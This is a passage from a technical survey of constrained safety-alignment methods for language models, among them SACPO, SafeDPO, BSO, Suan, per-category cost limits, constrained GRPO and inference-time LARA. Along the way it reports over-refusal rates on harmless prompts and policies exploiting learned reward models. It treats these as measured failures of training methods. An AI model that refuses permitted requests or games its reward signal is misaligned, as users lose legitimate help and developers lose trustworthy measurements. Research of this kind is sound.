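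The multiplier λ now sets the KL weight, β/λ. With β = 0.1, setting β/λ to 0.01 means λ = 10, and the safety step can then move far from the helpful model. Wachi and colleagues choose the ratio by trying several values. They decided against adjusting λ during training because each change requires another training run and measurements of a language model's safety are noisy. No step compares the average cost with τ, so the developer picks the model with the best balance of helpfulness and safety.

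SACPO's theory bounds the violation of the limit, but the bound grows exponentially with the estimation errors, including the error in λ, multiplied by 2/β. With β = 0.1 and score parameters bounded by 1, an error of 0.5 in λ alone contributes a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. The theorem also assumes that the policy already meets the limit on estimated scores, which SACPO never computes.

A variant called P-SACPO reduces the training this search requires. It runs the safety step once with a deliberately large λ, then averages the weights of that model and the helpful one in various proportions. This averaging doesn't follow the formula above, but it lets a developer try a new balance between helpfulness and safety without more training.

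The two steps don't need the same prompts or even the same kind of data. Wachi and colleagues also tried KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer. Using KTO for helpfulness and then DPO for safety worked well, but using DPO for helpfulness and then KTO for safety did much worse, for reasons they couldn't identify. Reversing the order of two DPO steps usually made little difference, though it produced a clear gap in one setting.

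GPT-4 rated the better SACPO models above Safe RLHF on helpfulness and harmlessness when both methods started from the same Alpaca-7B model. The advantage may not carry over to other models, since SACPO was much less safe than Safe RLHF in Peng and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.2-3B.

### Keeping an explicit multiplier

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* objects that SACPO requires the right λ in advance. Its own method also begins by training π_r on helpfulness pairs, but then alternates between training on harmlessness pairs and updating λ. For the more harmful answer y_h and the milder one y_m, the loss is −log σ(z), with

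$$z = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_h|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_h|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_r(y_m|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_m|x)} + \log\frac{\pi(y_m|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_m|x)}\right].$$

The π_r terms supply the reward, and subtracting the policy's own terms leaves the cost. But π_ref cancels:

$$z = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_m|x)}{\pi_r(y_m|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_h|x)}{\pi_r(y_h|x)}\right].$$

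This is the same loss as in SACPO's safety step. The two methods have the same objective when λ is the same, and the substantive addition is the loop that changes λ.

Preference pairs are not enough to update λ against a cost limit of zero. They rank answers but don't define which cost counts as zero, so the update also requires some absolute judgement of the policy's answers.

The convergence result bounds how far the final policy can fall short on the objective and how far it can violate the limit. With fixed data, these bounds depend on coverage, which is how well the pairs represent the prompts and answers that matter for the policy. If the best policy often gives a kind of answer that the pairs hardly contain, the bounds are weak. The online version instead collects new comparisons and uses a bonus to steer the policy towards unfamiliar answers.

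In the paper's experiments, primal-dual DPO did better than SACPO and SafeDPO and about as well as P-SACPO. It uses the same loss as SACPO, so its gain presumably comes from a better λ or other training details. P-SACPO's similar result suggests that a well-chosen mixture of two models can do about as well as the primal-dual loop.

### Letting the safety labels decide the winner

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also removes the separate helpfulness run and the harmlessness rankings. It trains one model in a single run, using helpfulness comparisons and a safe or unsafe label for each answer. A simple rule edits the comparison pairs before ordinary DPO training.

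| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Treatment | Extra margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keep the order | No |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep the order | Yes |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap the order | Yes |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drop the pair | – |

In the earlier example of the locked house, annotators may find unsafe instructions for defeating the lock more helpful than advice to call a locksmith. SafeDPO then reverses the preference and trains the model to prefer the advice to call a locksmith.

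The rule comes from the strict limit that Dai and colleagues first wrote down, c ≤ 0 for every answer. Kim and colleagues leave the reward of a safe answer unchanged and set the reward of an unsafe one to minus infinity. A safe answer is then always preferred to an unsafe one, however annotators judged its helpfulness, and two safe answers are still compared by reward. Two unsafe answers should both have zero probability, so their order doesn't matter. The target policy is the one RePO approaches as its penalty grows without bound.

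A large enough finite penalty has nearly the same effect. Suppose rewards differ by at most 10 points, β is 0.1, and the reference model gives a safe answer to every prompt at least 1% of the time. By the bound Kim and colleagues derive, a penalty of about 11.2 points is enough to keep unsafe answers below 0.1% under the best policy.

This method removes the threshold τ. Annotators set the standard by labeling answers safe or unsafe, and the permitted share of unsafe answers is zero. A developer who wants a different standard has to relabel the data. The labels also don't distinguish a mildly risky answer from a catastrophic one.

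#### What dropping pairs leaves out

Kim and colleagues prove that the loss on edited pairs equals the loss for the strict problem. But this loss recovers the strict policy only if comparisons in the data connect every unsafe answer to a safe one. Real datasets often contain only two answers to a prompt, and if both are unsafe, SafeDPO drops the pair and learns nothing from that prompt. This would remove 44% of the pairs in the first round of Safe RLHF data. Those pairs probably include many of the prompts on which the starting model most needed correction, so SafeDPO has to generalise to them from other prompts.

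The swap also makes labelling errors more harmful. Suppose annotators wrongly mark a useful, harmless answer as unsafe and pair it with a refusal. SafeDPO then trains the model to refuse, however strongly annotators preferred the useful answer. A cost model can partly average out such errors because it learns one scoring rule from many examples, but in SafeDPO each label directly affects how the policy is trained.

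#### What the margin does

For a safe answer y_s and an unsafe answer y_u, let

$$u = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_s|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_u|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_u|x)}.$$

Ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(u), while SafeDPO subtracts a margin Δ and minimises −log σ(u − Δ). The strength of each update is proportional to σ(Δ − u). At the start of training, u is zero, so the strength is 0.5 without a margin and almost 1 with Δ = 10, the value in the main experiments. The margin has a larger effect later in training. With β = 0.1, the strength doesn't fall to 0.5 until the log-odds between the two answers have moved by 100, which for 100-token answers is a relative shift of about one unit of log-probability per token.

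Kim and colleagues prove that the margin Δ doesn't change the optimal policy, because that policy gives unsafe answers zero probability whatever the margin. For the same reason, the loss on a safe–unsafe pair keeps falling as the gap between the answers widens and never reaches a minimum. β therefore no longer sets a natural stopping point, and the result depends on the margin, the learning rate and the length of training. In the experiments, margins from 0 to 20 all gave high safety, while Δ = 50 made the answers less helpful.

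#### Comparison with Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on the 30,000-pair Safe RLHF dataset and used the result as the starting model for SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and several DPO baselines. The table leaves out their SACPO results because those came from published models with a different starting point. The XSTest columns use GPT-5.1 as the judge. The other two columns come from five human annotators, who labelled two answers to each of 100 questions.

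| Method | Refuses harmless XSTest prompts | Safe on harmful XSTest prompts | Safe, human | Helpful, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 43.0% | 86.8% |
| DPO, helpfulness pairs | 0% | 14.5% | – | – |
| DPO, harmlessness pairs | 4.0% | 81.5% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% | 93.2% | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% | 94.3% | 49.9% |

The human ratings don't show a clear difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. With 200 answers per method, each safety rate has a margin of error of more than three points. On XSTest, SafeDPO eliminated the unsafe answers but refused nearly four times as many harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strict limit. SafeDPO's large margin could also be responsible, but they report XSTest results only for the main setting, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

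The clearest evidence for the swap comes from a different baseline, which uses only pairs in which the more helpful answer is already safe. It differs from SafeDPO only in leaving out the swapped pairs. Both used a margin of 10, and the project's unified cost model rated 62.1% of the baseline's answers safe, against 97.2% of SafeDPO's. Deleting the examples that reward harm is therefore much less effective than reversing them. SafeDPO's safety rate also stayed between 95.5% and 97.9% on models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

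### Is the safety margin only a heuristic?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, make a specific criticism of SafeDPO: its margin is a heuristic that Kim and colleagues added without deriving it from the optimisation objective. Their own derivation starts from the penalised reward r − Cs, where s is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. For the more helpful answer y_w and the less helpful answer y_l, the best policy satisfies

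$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - C(s_w - s_l).$$

Here u denotes the left side, now measured between y_w and y_l. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that annotators prefer y_l to y_w are e^(−(r_w − r_l)). The policy determines a second ratio, R = e^(−(u + C(s_w − s_l))). If the two ratios match for every pair, the policy is optimal. Nguyen and colleagues call this density-ratio matching.

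They measure the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function h and its tangent line. After removing a constant that doesn't depend on the policy, the loss for each pair is

$$h'(R)\,R - h(R) - h'(1/R).$$

Each suitable h gives a different training method with the same optimum. One choice gives log(1 + R), which equals −log σ(u + C(s_w − s_l)). This is SafeDPO's formula with C in place of Δ, so SafeDPO's margin follows from the penalised reward.

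However, the derivation uses the original helpfulness labels, while SafeDPO applies the margin after swapping. Suppose an unsafe answer has a reward 2 points higher than a safe one, so annotators prefer it 88% of the time, and C is 5. With the original labels, the loss is lowest at u = 2 − 5 = −3, a finite preference for the safe answer. If the safe answer wins every comparison after the swap, the loss keeps falling as the preference for that answer grows. The swapped labels therefore already act like an infinite penalty, and the margin adds further pressure toward the safe answer.

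Nguyen and colleagues apply the same swap and drop rules in their practical algorithm, because a large C makes the original loss unstable. Their theorem for a finite C therefore doesn't describe the policy they train, and their criticism of SafeDPO could also be made of the margin that remains in their loss. The derivation still explains the form of the margin and leads to a wider family of losses.

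The paper's preferred loss gives more weight to pairs in which a safe answer beats an unsafe one. The weight grows like R^(a+1), where a is a tunable parameter, while pairs with two safe answers start at a constant weight. With C = 30 and a = 0.2, the best values in the paper's experiments, the formula gives a safe–unsafe pair about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as much influence as a safe–safe pair at the start of training. Gradient clipping or something similar presumably limits the updates.

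The tests used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2-3B, with the same Safe RLHF dataset and scorers for every method. BSO had the best combination of learned reward and safety on both models, with a larger advantage on the smaller one. But Nguyen and colleagues tuned C and a on the smaller model using the same kind of evaluation, and at C = 30 BSO's safety was only slightly higher than SafeDPO's. Safety fell once C reached 40, and both reward and safety collapsed at the highest values of a.

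### Does direct training hold the policy in place?

In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) criticise direct methods more broadly. They argue that these methods replace the KL penalty with a flawed surrogate that has different optimal solutions, which allows the probability of the preferred answer to fall sharply during training (likelihood displacement). They also argue that training rarely reaches the theoretical optimum, so the size and direction of each update matter more than the solution the loss would eventually reach.

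Displacement can occur because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 10% to 5% while the rejected one falls from 5% to 0.5%. The preferred answer goes from 2 times as likely as the rejected one to 10 times as likely, so the loss improves, but 9.5 percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the pair. Those answers could be good, harmful or nonsensical without changing the loss on this pair. The true KL penalty would also cover answers outside the pair.

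Suan therefore adds a separate charge for moving either answer away from the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w|x) - \log\pi(y_l|x) + m\big) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\Big(\tfrac12\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big).$$

Here y_w is the safe answer, y_l is the unsafe one and m is a positive hyperparameter. SafeDPO subtracts its margin, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart for longer, whereas Suan adds m, so the push fades sooner once the model ranks the pair correctly. The cosh term grows when either answer's probability rises or falls, but its gradient is bounded, so it can't overwhelm the rest of the training. The term covers only the two answers in the pair, so it reduces displacement but doesn't restore the full KL penalty.

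Suan also does not solve the constrained problem. It has no reward, cost, threshold or multiplier, and it relies on the starting model for helpfulness.

Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned eight open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on the Alpaca instructions, then trained each on Safe RLHF data with four methods. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers. The table shows their results averaged over the eight models.

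| Method | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Refuses harmless prompts, XSTest | Refuses harmless prompts, OR-Bench | Answer quality, AlpacaEval (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

Suan kept the quality of the starting models and refused far fewer harmless requests than DPO or SafeDPO, but it gave more than twice as many unsafe answers to harmful requests. This is a good compromise for many uses, but the results don't support the paper's claim of superior safety.

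The tuning also favoured Suan. Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings using some of the benchmarks used in the comparison, but ran the other methods at their published defaults. They trained small adapters on compressed models, with a learning rate 200 times that in the published SafeDPO settings. Adapters usually need higher rates, but SafeDPO's margin of 10 may behave differently in this setup. They also varied β for DPO and SafeDPO on Llama 3.1, and Suan still did better on over-refusal and quality.

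### What a developer loses without a cost model

Safe RLHF measures the cost of the policy's new answers at every step. The training losses of SACPO, SafeDPO, BSO and Suan don't include this measurement, so they can keep improving even if the policy starts giving a kind of harmful answer that the preference pairs don't contain. A developer can still sample answers and have people or a classifier check them, but the result doesn't automatically change the training. Kim et al. and Nguyen et al. both removed the cost model from training but still use one, the unified Beaver cost model, to evaluate their finished policies.

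The developer also can no longer specify a particular average cost. Changing β/λ in SACPO, or the margin in SafeDPO and BSO, changes the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but neither setting corresponds to a stated level of harm, so the developer has to train several models, measure each one and choose. Primal-dual DPO keeps an adjustable multiplier but requires repeated training and extra information about cost. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) keeps some feedback in a direct method by adapting a separate safety margin for each category of harm.

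With fixed pairs, safety training also depends on which models wrote the answers. A strong new model may rarely produce the crude harmful answers in an old dataset, so making them even less likely may do little to correct the mistakes it does make. Dai and colleagues dealt with this by collecting new answers and attacks in each round. Direct methods could do the same, since they could train on new pairs with safety labels without retraining a reward or cost model.

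### Overoptimization without a separate scorer

A policy trained directly on preference pairs has no reward model to exploit, and evaluations by Kim and colleagues show why this is an advantage. They graded the policies with version 1.0 of the Beaver scorers, which closely resemble the ones used in their Safe RLHF training. Safe RLHF scored 10 and SafeDPO scored 1.3 on a reward scale from 0 to 10, but human annotators found the two equally helpful.

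A direct method can still exploit the preference data. DPO treats the policy's own log-probability ratios as a reward, and training can improve that implicit reward while the answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) found that direct methods degrade at high KL divergence much as RLHF does, often before one full pass through the data.

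Newer safety experiments show similar damage. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests, the probability of preferred answers fell sharply as Gemma-2 trained with DPO and SafeDPO. SafeDPO also reduced Gemma-2's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 64% to 33%, while Suan left it at 64%. Qwen-3 lost less than one point under SafeDPO, so the damage depends strongly on the model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also report severe overfitting in safety training in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They attribute it to models understanding one answer in a pair better than the other, and they adjust the strength of training on each answer to compensate.

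These failures can be harder to notice than reward hacking in Safe RLHF, where a developer can compare the learned scores with human judgements of the same answers. In direct training, the easiest signal to check is the loss on the pairs, but a SafeDPO run can keep lowering it indefinitely by widening gaps that are already large enough. A developer therefore needs to check newly generated answers to both harmful and ordinary prompts during training, and stop when the answers to either kind of prompt get worse.

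## What changes when each kind of harm has its own cost model and limit?

A harmful answer can be an insult, a leaked address or a working recipe for poison, and Safe RLHF scores all of them on one scale. A single limit lets a model offset more of one kind of harm with less of another. Separate cost models and limits prevent this, but each category then needs enough labels, and several Lagrange multipliers have to converge at once.

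### How one score hides a category

Suppose a third of the training prompts invite insults, a third ask for private information and a third ask for dangerous instructions. The limit on average cost is −2.

| | Insults | Private information | Dangerous instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| After training | −7 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

The average cost falls by three points and the model meets its limit, but the cost of its answers about dangerous instructions rises from −1 to 2.

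With one λ for all categories of harm, the policy can offset harm in one category by reducing it in another, just as it can offset a harmful answer with safer ones. It cuts cost wherever that sacrifices the least reward. Removing an insult usually sacrifices little, while withholding dangerous instructions sacrifices much more, at least when the reward model's annotators ignored safety.

A pooled score would be easier to defend if it gave dangerous instructions a much higher cost than insults, but the Safe RLHF labels provide little basis for this difference. Annotators never compare answers to different prompts, and they give an insult and a recipe for poison the same "unsafe" label.

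With m cost models c_1, …, c_m and a threshold τ_i for each, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c_i] \le \tau_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

Each limit has its own multiplier λ_i, and the best policy for a given set of multipliers is

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i c_i(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

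Each multiplier λ_i responds only to its own category, so if every category in the example had a limit of −2, the multiplier for insults would fall and the other two would rise. A pooled limit on the average cost amounts to forcing all the multipliers to be equal.

Any policy that meets every separate limit also meets a pooled limit set at their average. With perfect training, separate limits therefore can't make the model more helpful than the pooled limit would, so a developer would adopt them to protect against each kind of harm.

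### Are there enough labels?

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) extended the 14 harm categories of *BeaverTails* to 19, including separate categories for economic crime, white-collar crime and cybercrime. Its dataset has 265,000 question-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts.

It also grades unsafe pairs by severity. Minor harm is brief, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm needs intervention by professionals or the government, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. For privacy, giving away a friend's contact details is minor, disclosing health records is moderate, and leaking millions of people's records is severe.

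These labels could support separate cost models, but Ji and colleagues trained only one. The harmlessness rankings also cover harm as a whole, not each category, so a developer who wanted 19 cost models would have to train them mainly on yes-or-no labels, with severity as a coarse substitute for rankings. That could be a disadvantage, since the 14 category classifiers in *BeaverTails* provided a weaker training signal than the ranking-based cost model.

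Severity might be a better basis for limits than topic, because a developer could then tolerate some minor harm and almost no severe harm. But severity is hard to recognise automatically. The classifier that Ji and colleagues trained found 64% of the severe pairs and 47% of the minor ones. It also labelled 2.65% of the pairs that weren't severe as severe. If that error rate carried over to new answers, a policy that gave no severely harmful answers would still have a measured severe-harm rate of 2.65%. It could meet a limit of 1% only by also avoiding answers that the classifier wrongly labels as severe.

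The data is weakest for rare categories of harm. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that some categories are underrepresented and plan to collect more examples. A category that applied to 0.5% of their pairs would have about 1,300 positive examples. If a developer held out a tenth of those examples for testing, a measured detection rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

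The shortage gets worse during training. If 0.5% of a policy's answers are harmful in some category, a batch of 128 answers contains no such answer 53% of the time. The multiplier for that category would then change mostly by chance. Averaging over all prompts also dilutes the category's harm rate. If 1% of prompts concern weapons and half of the answers to them are harmful, the harm rate is 0.5% over all prompts but 50% over weapons prompts. A developer could avoid both problems by reserving a fixed number of prompts for each category in every batch and applying the category's limit only to those prompts.

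### Methods that handle several limits

#### One-shot dualization

The closed-form dual of Huang and colleagues extends directly to a vector of multipliers. With 14 cost models, a developer would score the same 128,000 stored answers with each model, producing about 1.8 million scores, and then search for 14 multipliers instead of one. The search remains convex, and the policy still needs only one training run. The version without scorers scales less well because it requires training a preliminary language model for each limit. For 14 categories, that means training 15 preliminary models, including one for helpfulness, before the final one.

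Huang and colleagues prove their results for any number of limits, but each of their experiments used only one. They predicted average cost accurately in those experiments, but that doesn't show whether 14 such predictions would hold at once.

#### Constrained GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds multipliers to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't use PPO's learned estimate of expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage as its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

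The multipliers share a fixed total weight with the reward:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_r} + \sum_{j=1}^m e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_r = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i.$$

Training adjusts the numbers z_i. This weighting generalises the division by 1 + λ in Safe RLHF, and it lets one badly violated limit dominate the update without making the update larger. The starting values need care when there are many limits, because with 14 categories and equal z's, the reward would get only a fifteenth of the weight.

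Girgis and colleagues focus on whether a developer combines the reward and costs into one score before standardising it, or standardises each of them before combining them. Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 1 within a group, the insult cost 4 and the danger cost 0.5, and the three vary independently. Their weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the developer combines first, the effective weights on the standardised scores are 0.44, 0.87 and 0.22. Insults then count four times as much as danger, although their multiplier is half as large. Changing any one multiplier also changes the shared standard deviation, and therefore the effective weights of the reward and the other costs.

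Standardising first removes this distortion, and it did better in all of these comparisons:

| Test | Combine first | Standardise first | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, real scenes | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.737 |
| Driving score, synthetic scenes | 0.436 | 0.516 | 0.536 |
| Correct maths answers, 1.5B model | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| Correct maths answers, 3B model | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
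| Correct maths answers, 7B model | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

These tests cover driving, maths and a small grid world, not harmful text. The driving model had limits on collisions, leaving the road area and driving in the wrong direction, each with a target of 99% compliance. It missed all three targets on the real scenes of a deliberately hard test set, reaching 95.7%, 92.8% and 98.9%. Training rewarded the maths models for short solutions and set minimum rates for correctness, formatting and whole-number answers. The grid world had limits on stepping in lava and running down a battery.

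Standardising the costs within a harm category can exaggerate small differences between answers. If every answer in a group has a danger cost between −5.0 and −4.9, dividing by the standard deviation makes those differences look as large as the difference between a refusal and a bomb recipe. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective.

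*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to set three limits on models that answer spatial questions about images. The reasoning must match the final answer, its statements must describe the image correctly, and the boxes the model draws must surround the right objects. Each limit has its own capped multiplier. The share of answers contradicted by their own reasoning fell from 24.5% to 1.7%, and accuracy rose slightly compared with ordinary GRPO. The method also averages each score only over the answers it applies to, the remedy suggested above for rare categories.

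#### MultiRisk

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun et al., 2026) does use harm categories, but it filters finished answers and doesn't train the model. It uses Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 14 categories, to score Alpaca-7B's answers to prompts from the Safe RLHF data. One score averages the probabilities of violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. Another averages those of non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. A third measures how uncertain Alpaca-7B was about its own wording. If any score exceeds its threshold, the system replaces the answer with a short refusal. The other eight Llama Guard categories have no limit.

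The method chooses the thresholds one at a time, using 500 calibration examples. For each score, it guarantees that the expected loss on a new prompt stays within a budget. In tests on another 500 examples, the losses, averaged over ten random splits, stayed close to their budgets.

But each budget limits the unhelpfulness of the refusals that its score triggers, not the amount of harm. Suppose every refusal adds one unit of loss and the budget for violent harm is 0.1. The filter then refuses the 10% of answers with the highest violence scores. If 25% of the answers are dangerous, at least 15% get past this filter. If only 2% are dangerous, the filter needlessly refuses at least 8% of all answers, because the method uses nearly the whole budget.

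Joshi and colleagues call these limits safety constraints, but tightening one lets more dangerous answers through. To cap harm, the loss for each category would have to count the harmful answers that the system releases. Their baseline was another way of choosing thresholds. It did worse because it corrects more cautiously for setting several thresholds at once. They didn't compare category scores with a single pooled score.

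### What goes wrong as limits are added

#### Limits that conflict

A developer may be able to meet each limit alone but not all of them together. The multipliers of the conflicting limits can then keep rising, as a single multiplier does when its limit is infeasible. Limits on different harms rarely conflict with each other, because a plain refusal usually lowers all the harm costs, but they do conflict with limits on over-refusal.

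*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) sets a minimum probability of refusal for every unsafe prompt and a maximum for every safe one. It gives each training example its own multiplier, rather than one per category, because an average can hide failures on inputs that are rare in the data.

Since some of these limits may be impossible to meet, they let training loosen a limit at a price. Applied to category limits, the constraint becomes E[c_i] ≤ τ_i + u_i, and the objective loses ηu_i². The best amount of loosening is then

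$$u_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{2\eta}.$$

With η = 1, a multiplier of 4 loosens its limit by two points. A developer could use a larger η for weapons than for insults, so that the limit on insults loosens more easily. Across tasks that included safety, Hounie and colleagues report fewer large violations than with average limits, but they didn't divide harm into categories.

#### Categories that overlap

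In the *PKU-SafeRLHF* labels, economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, the highest reported. When two costs rise and fall together, it is hard to tell during training which multiplier should rise. Huang and colleagues prove that there is only one right set of multipliers as long as no weighted combination of the costs is the same for every answer to a prompt.

The curvature of the dual function shows how serious the overlap is. For two costs with equal variance and correlation ρ, the curvature is proportional to 1 + ρ when both multipliers rise together and to 1 − ρ when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. At a correlation of 0.55, the ratio of these curvatures is 3.4, which is manageable. At 0.95 it would be 39, and the split between the two multipliers could drift for a long time. This drift does little damage while the two costs are nearly the same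 for each answer, because multipliers of 3 and 0 then give nearly the same policy as 0 and 3. It matters once the policy finds answers that are harmful in only one of the two categories.

Several multipliers can also oscillate at different speeds. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates this with a simple problem in which ordinary updates spiral away from the solution. With step size α and coupling strength σ between the policy and a multiplier, each update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²). The example has no KL penalty, which would damp the spiral if the steps were small enough. The paper proposes predicting the next gradient before each update and proves that the final policy then converges, at least when training can choose any distribution over answers.

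#### Different scales and more false alarms

Separately trained cost models will usually have different scales. If λ changes by addition, doubling a cost's scale doubles both the measured violation and the effect of λ, so the penalty responds four times as fast. The same learning rate may therefore be too slow for one category of harm and unstable for another. Dhillon and colleagues found that learned multipliers were extremely sensitive to the learning rate even with only two limits.

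False alarms add up as well. If 14 classifiers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers, and their errors are independent, about 13% of harmless answers get at least one flag. With 19 classifiers, it is 17%. A filter that blocks any flagged answer would block all of these. False alarms matter less in training, because a category with no violation has a multiplier near zero, so its false alarms have little effect. But if the limit on a rare harm is strict, its multiplier may stay high largely because of false alarms.

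### Do separate limits beat one pooled cost?

There is almost no direct evidence. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare separate limits for each category of harm with a single pooled limit, using the same language model and data. Cat-DPO has a similar aim and adapts a safety margin for each category, but it trains directly on preferences and has no multiplier for each cost model. Constrained GRPO and *Faithful GRPO* show that three multipliers can work together, but their experiments are on driving, maths and images.

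In the closest earlier result, *BeaverTails* found that using the highest of 14 category probabilities as the cost worked better than using their mean. With the highest probability, a low score in one category can't offset a high score in another, so this is weak support for keeping categories separate. But both versions had only one limit, and both performed worse than the ordinary pooled cost model.

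Before training any new models, a developer could label answers from Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3 by harm category and compare the harm rates. If every category improved by a similar amount, separate limits would probably add little. If the overall rate fell while a dangerous category stayed the same or got worse, that category would need its own limit, and the developer might need only one or two extra multipliers instead of 19.

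## Can the constraint be applied while the model is generating an answer?

Training builds a cost limit into a model's weights, so a developer who wants a different limit usually has to train again. The developer can instead leave the language model frozen and use the reward and cost models while it answers, though every answer then takes more computation. The same model could work under a strict limit on a homework site for children and a looser one at a security firm.

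A developer can apply the constraint during generation in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N complete answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Token-level steering changes the next-token probabilities as the model writes.

### Choosing among complete answers

Either approach needs a score that reflects the cost limit. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), a 2026 method from Chittepu and colleagues, uses r − λc and finds λ in advance:

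1. The frozen model writes several answers to each prompt in a small calibration set, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. A binary search finds the λ at which the estimated average cost equals τ. It uses the same dual function as one-shot dualization.
3. The developer puts r − λc in place of the plain reward in an existing sampling or steering method.

One-shot dualization would now train a policy at this λ, but LARA skips the training. Changing the limit requires repeating only the search, using the stored scores.

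Suppose a user asks how to lose weight quickly, and the model writes four answers.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| General advice on diet | 2 | −4 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Detailed fasting plan with warnings | 4 | −1 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Plan that misuses prescription drugs | 5 | 3 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

The system returns the plan that misuses drugs at λ = 0.2, the fasting plan between 0.25 and about 0.67, the general advice at λ = 1, and the refusal above 2. As λ changes, the choice for a single prompt changes in jumps, but the average cost over thousands of prompts changes fairly smoothly.

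#### What the calibrated λ guarantees

The theory behind λ describes a policy, π_λ, that reweights complete answers from the reference model by exp((r − λc)/β). Chittepu and colleagues therefore treat λ as exact for methods that sample whole answers, including best-of-N, but for best-of-N it is only approximate. Best-of-N has no β and always returns the top-scoring sample, whereas π_λ spreads its probability over many answers. The number of samples, N, takes β's place in limiting divergence from the reference model, because the KL divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N−1)/N, or about 2.05 for 20 answers and 4.30 for 200. As N grows, best-of-N moves towards always returning the highest-scoring answer the model could write, not towards π_λ.

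The approximation is good if β is small and N equals the number of calibration answers per prompt. Nearly all the calibration weight then falls on the top answer in each group, the one best-of-N would return. LARA's experiments used 20 answers per prompt for both calibration and selection. Chittepu and colleagues advise against selecting from fewer, because the selection would then move less far from the base model than the calibration assumed.

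A developer could also simulate best-of-N directly on the stored answers. For any group of answers, the cost of the one with the highest r − λc never rises as λ grows, so the binary search still works and doesn't need β.

λ is only a heuristic for token-level steering. To sample from π_λ one token at a time, the system would have to average exp((r − λc)/β) over every possible way of finishing the answer after each candidate token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and ten tokens left, there are about 10⁴⁵ continuations. Practical methods score the unfinished answer instead, which doesn't guarantee that the finished answers will meet the limit on average.

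LARA also comes with a theorem about how close the estimated λ is to the right one. It assumes that rewards lie between −R and R and costs between −C and C, that the calibration prompts and answers are independent samples, and that the right λ lies inside the search range from 0 to Λ. The dual function must also curve upwards by at least a fixed amount throughout that range. The error bound then includes a term for having only K answers per prompt:

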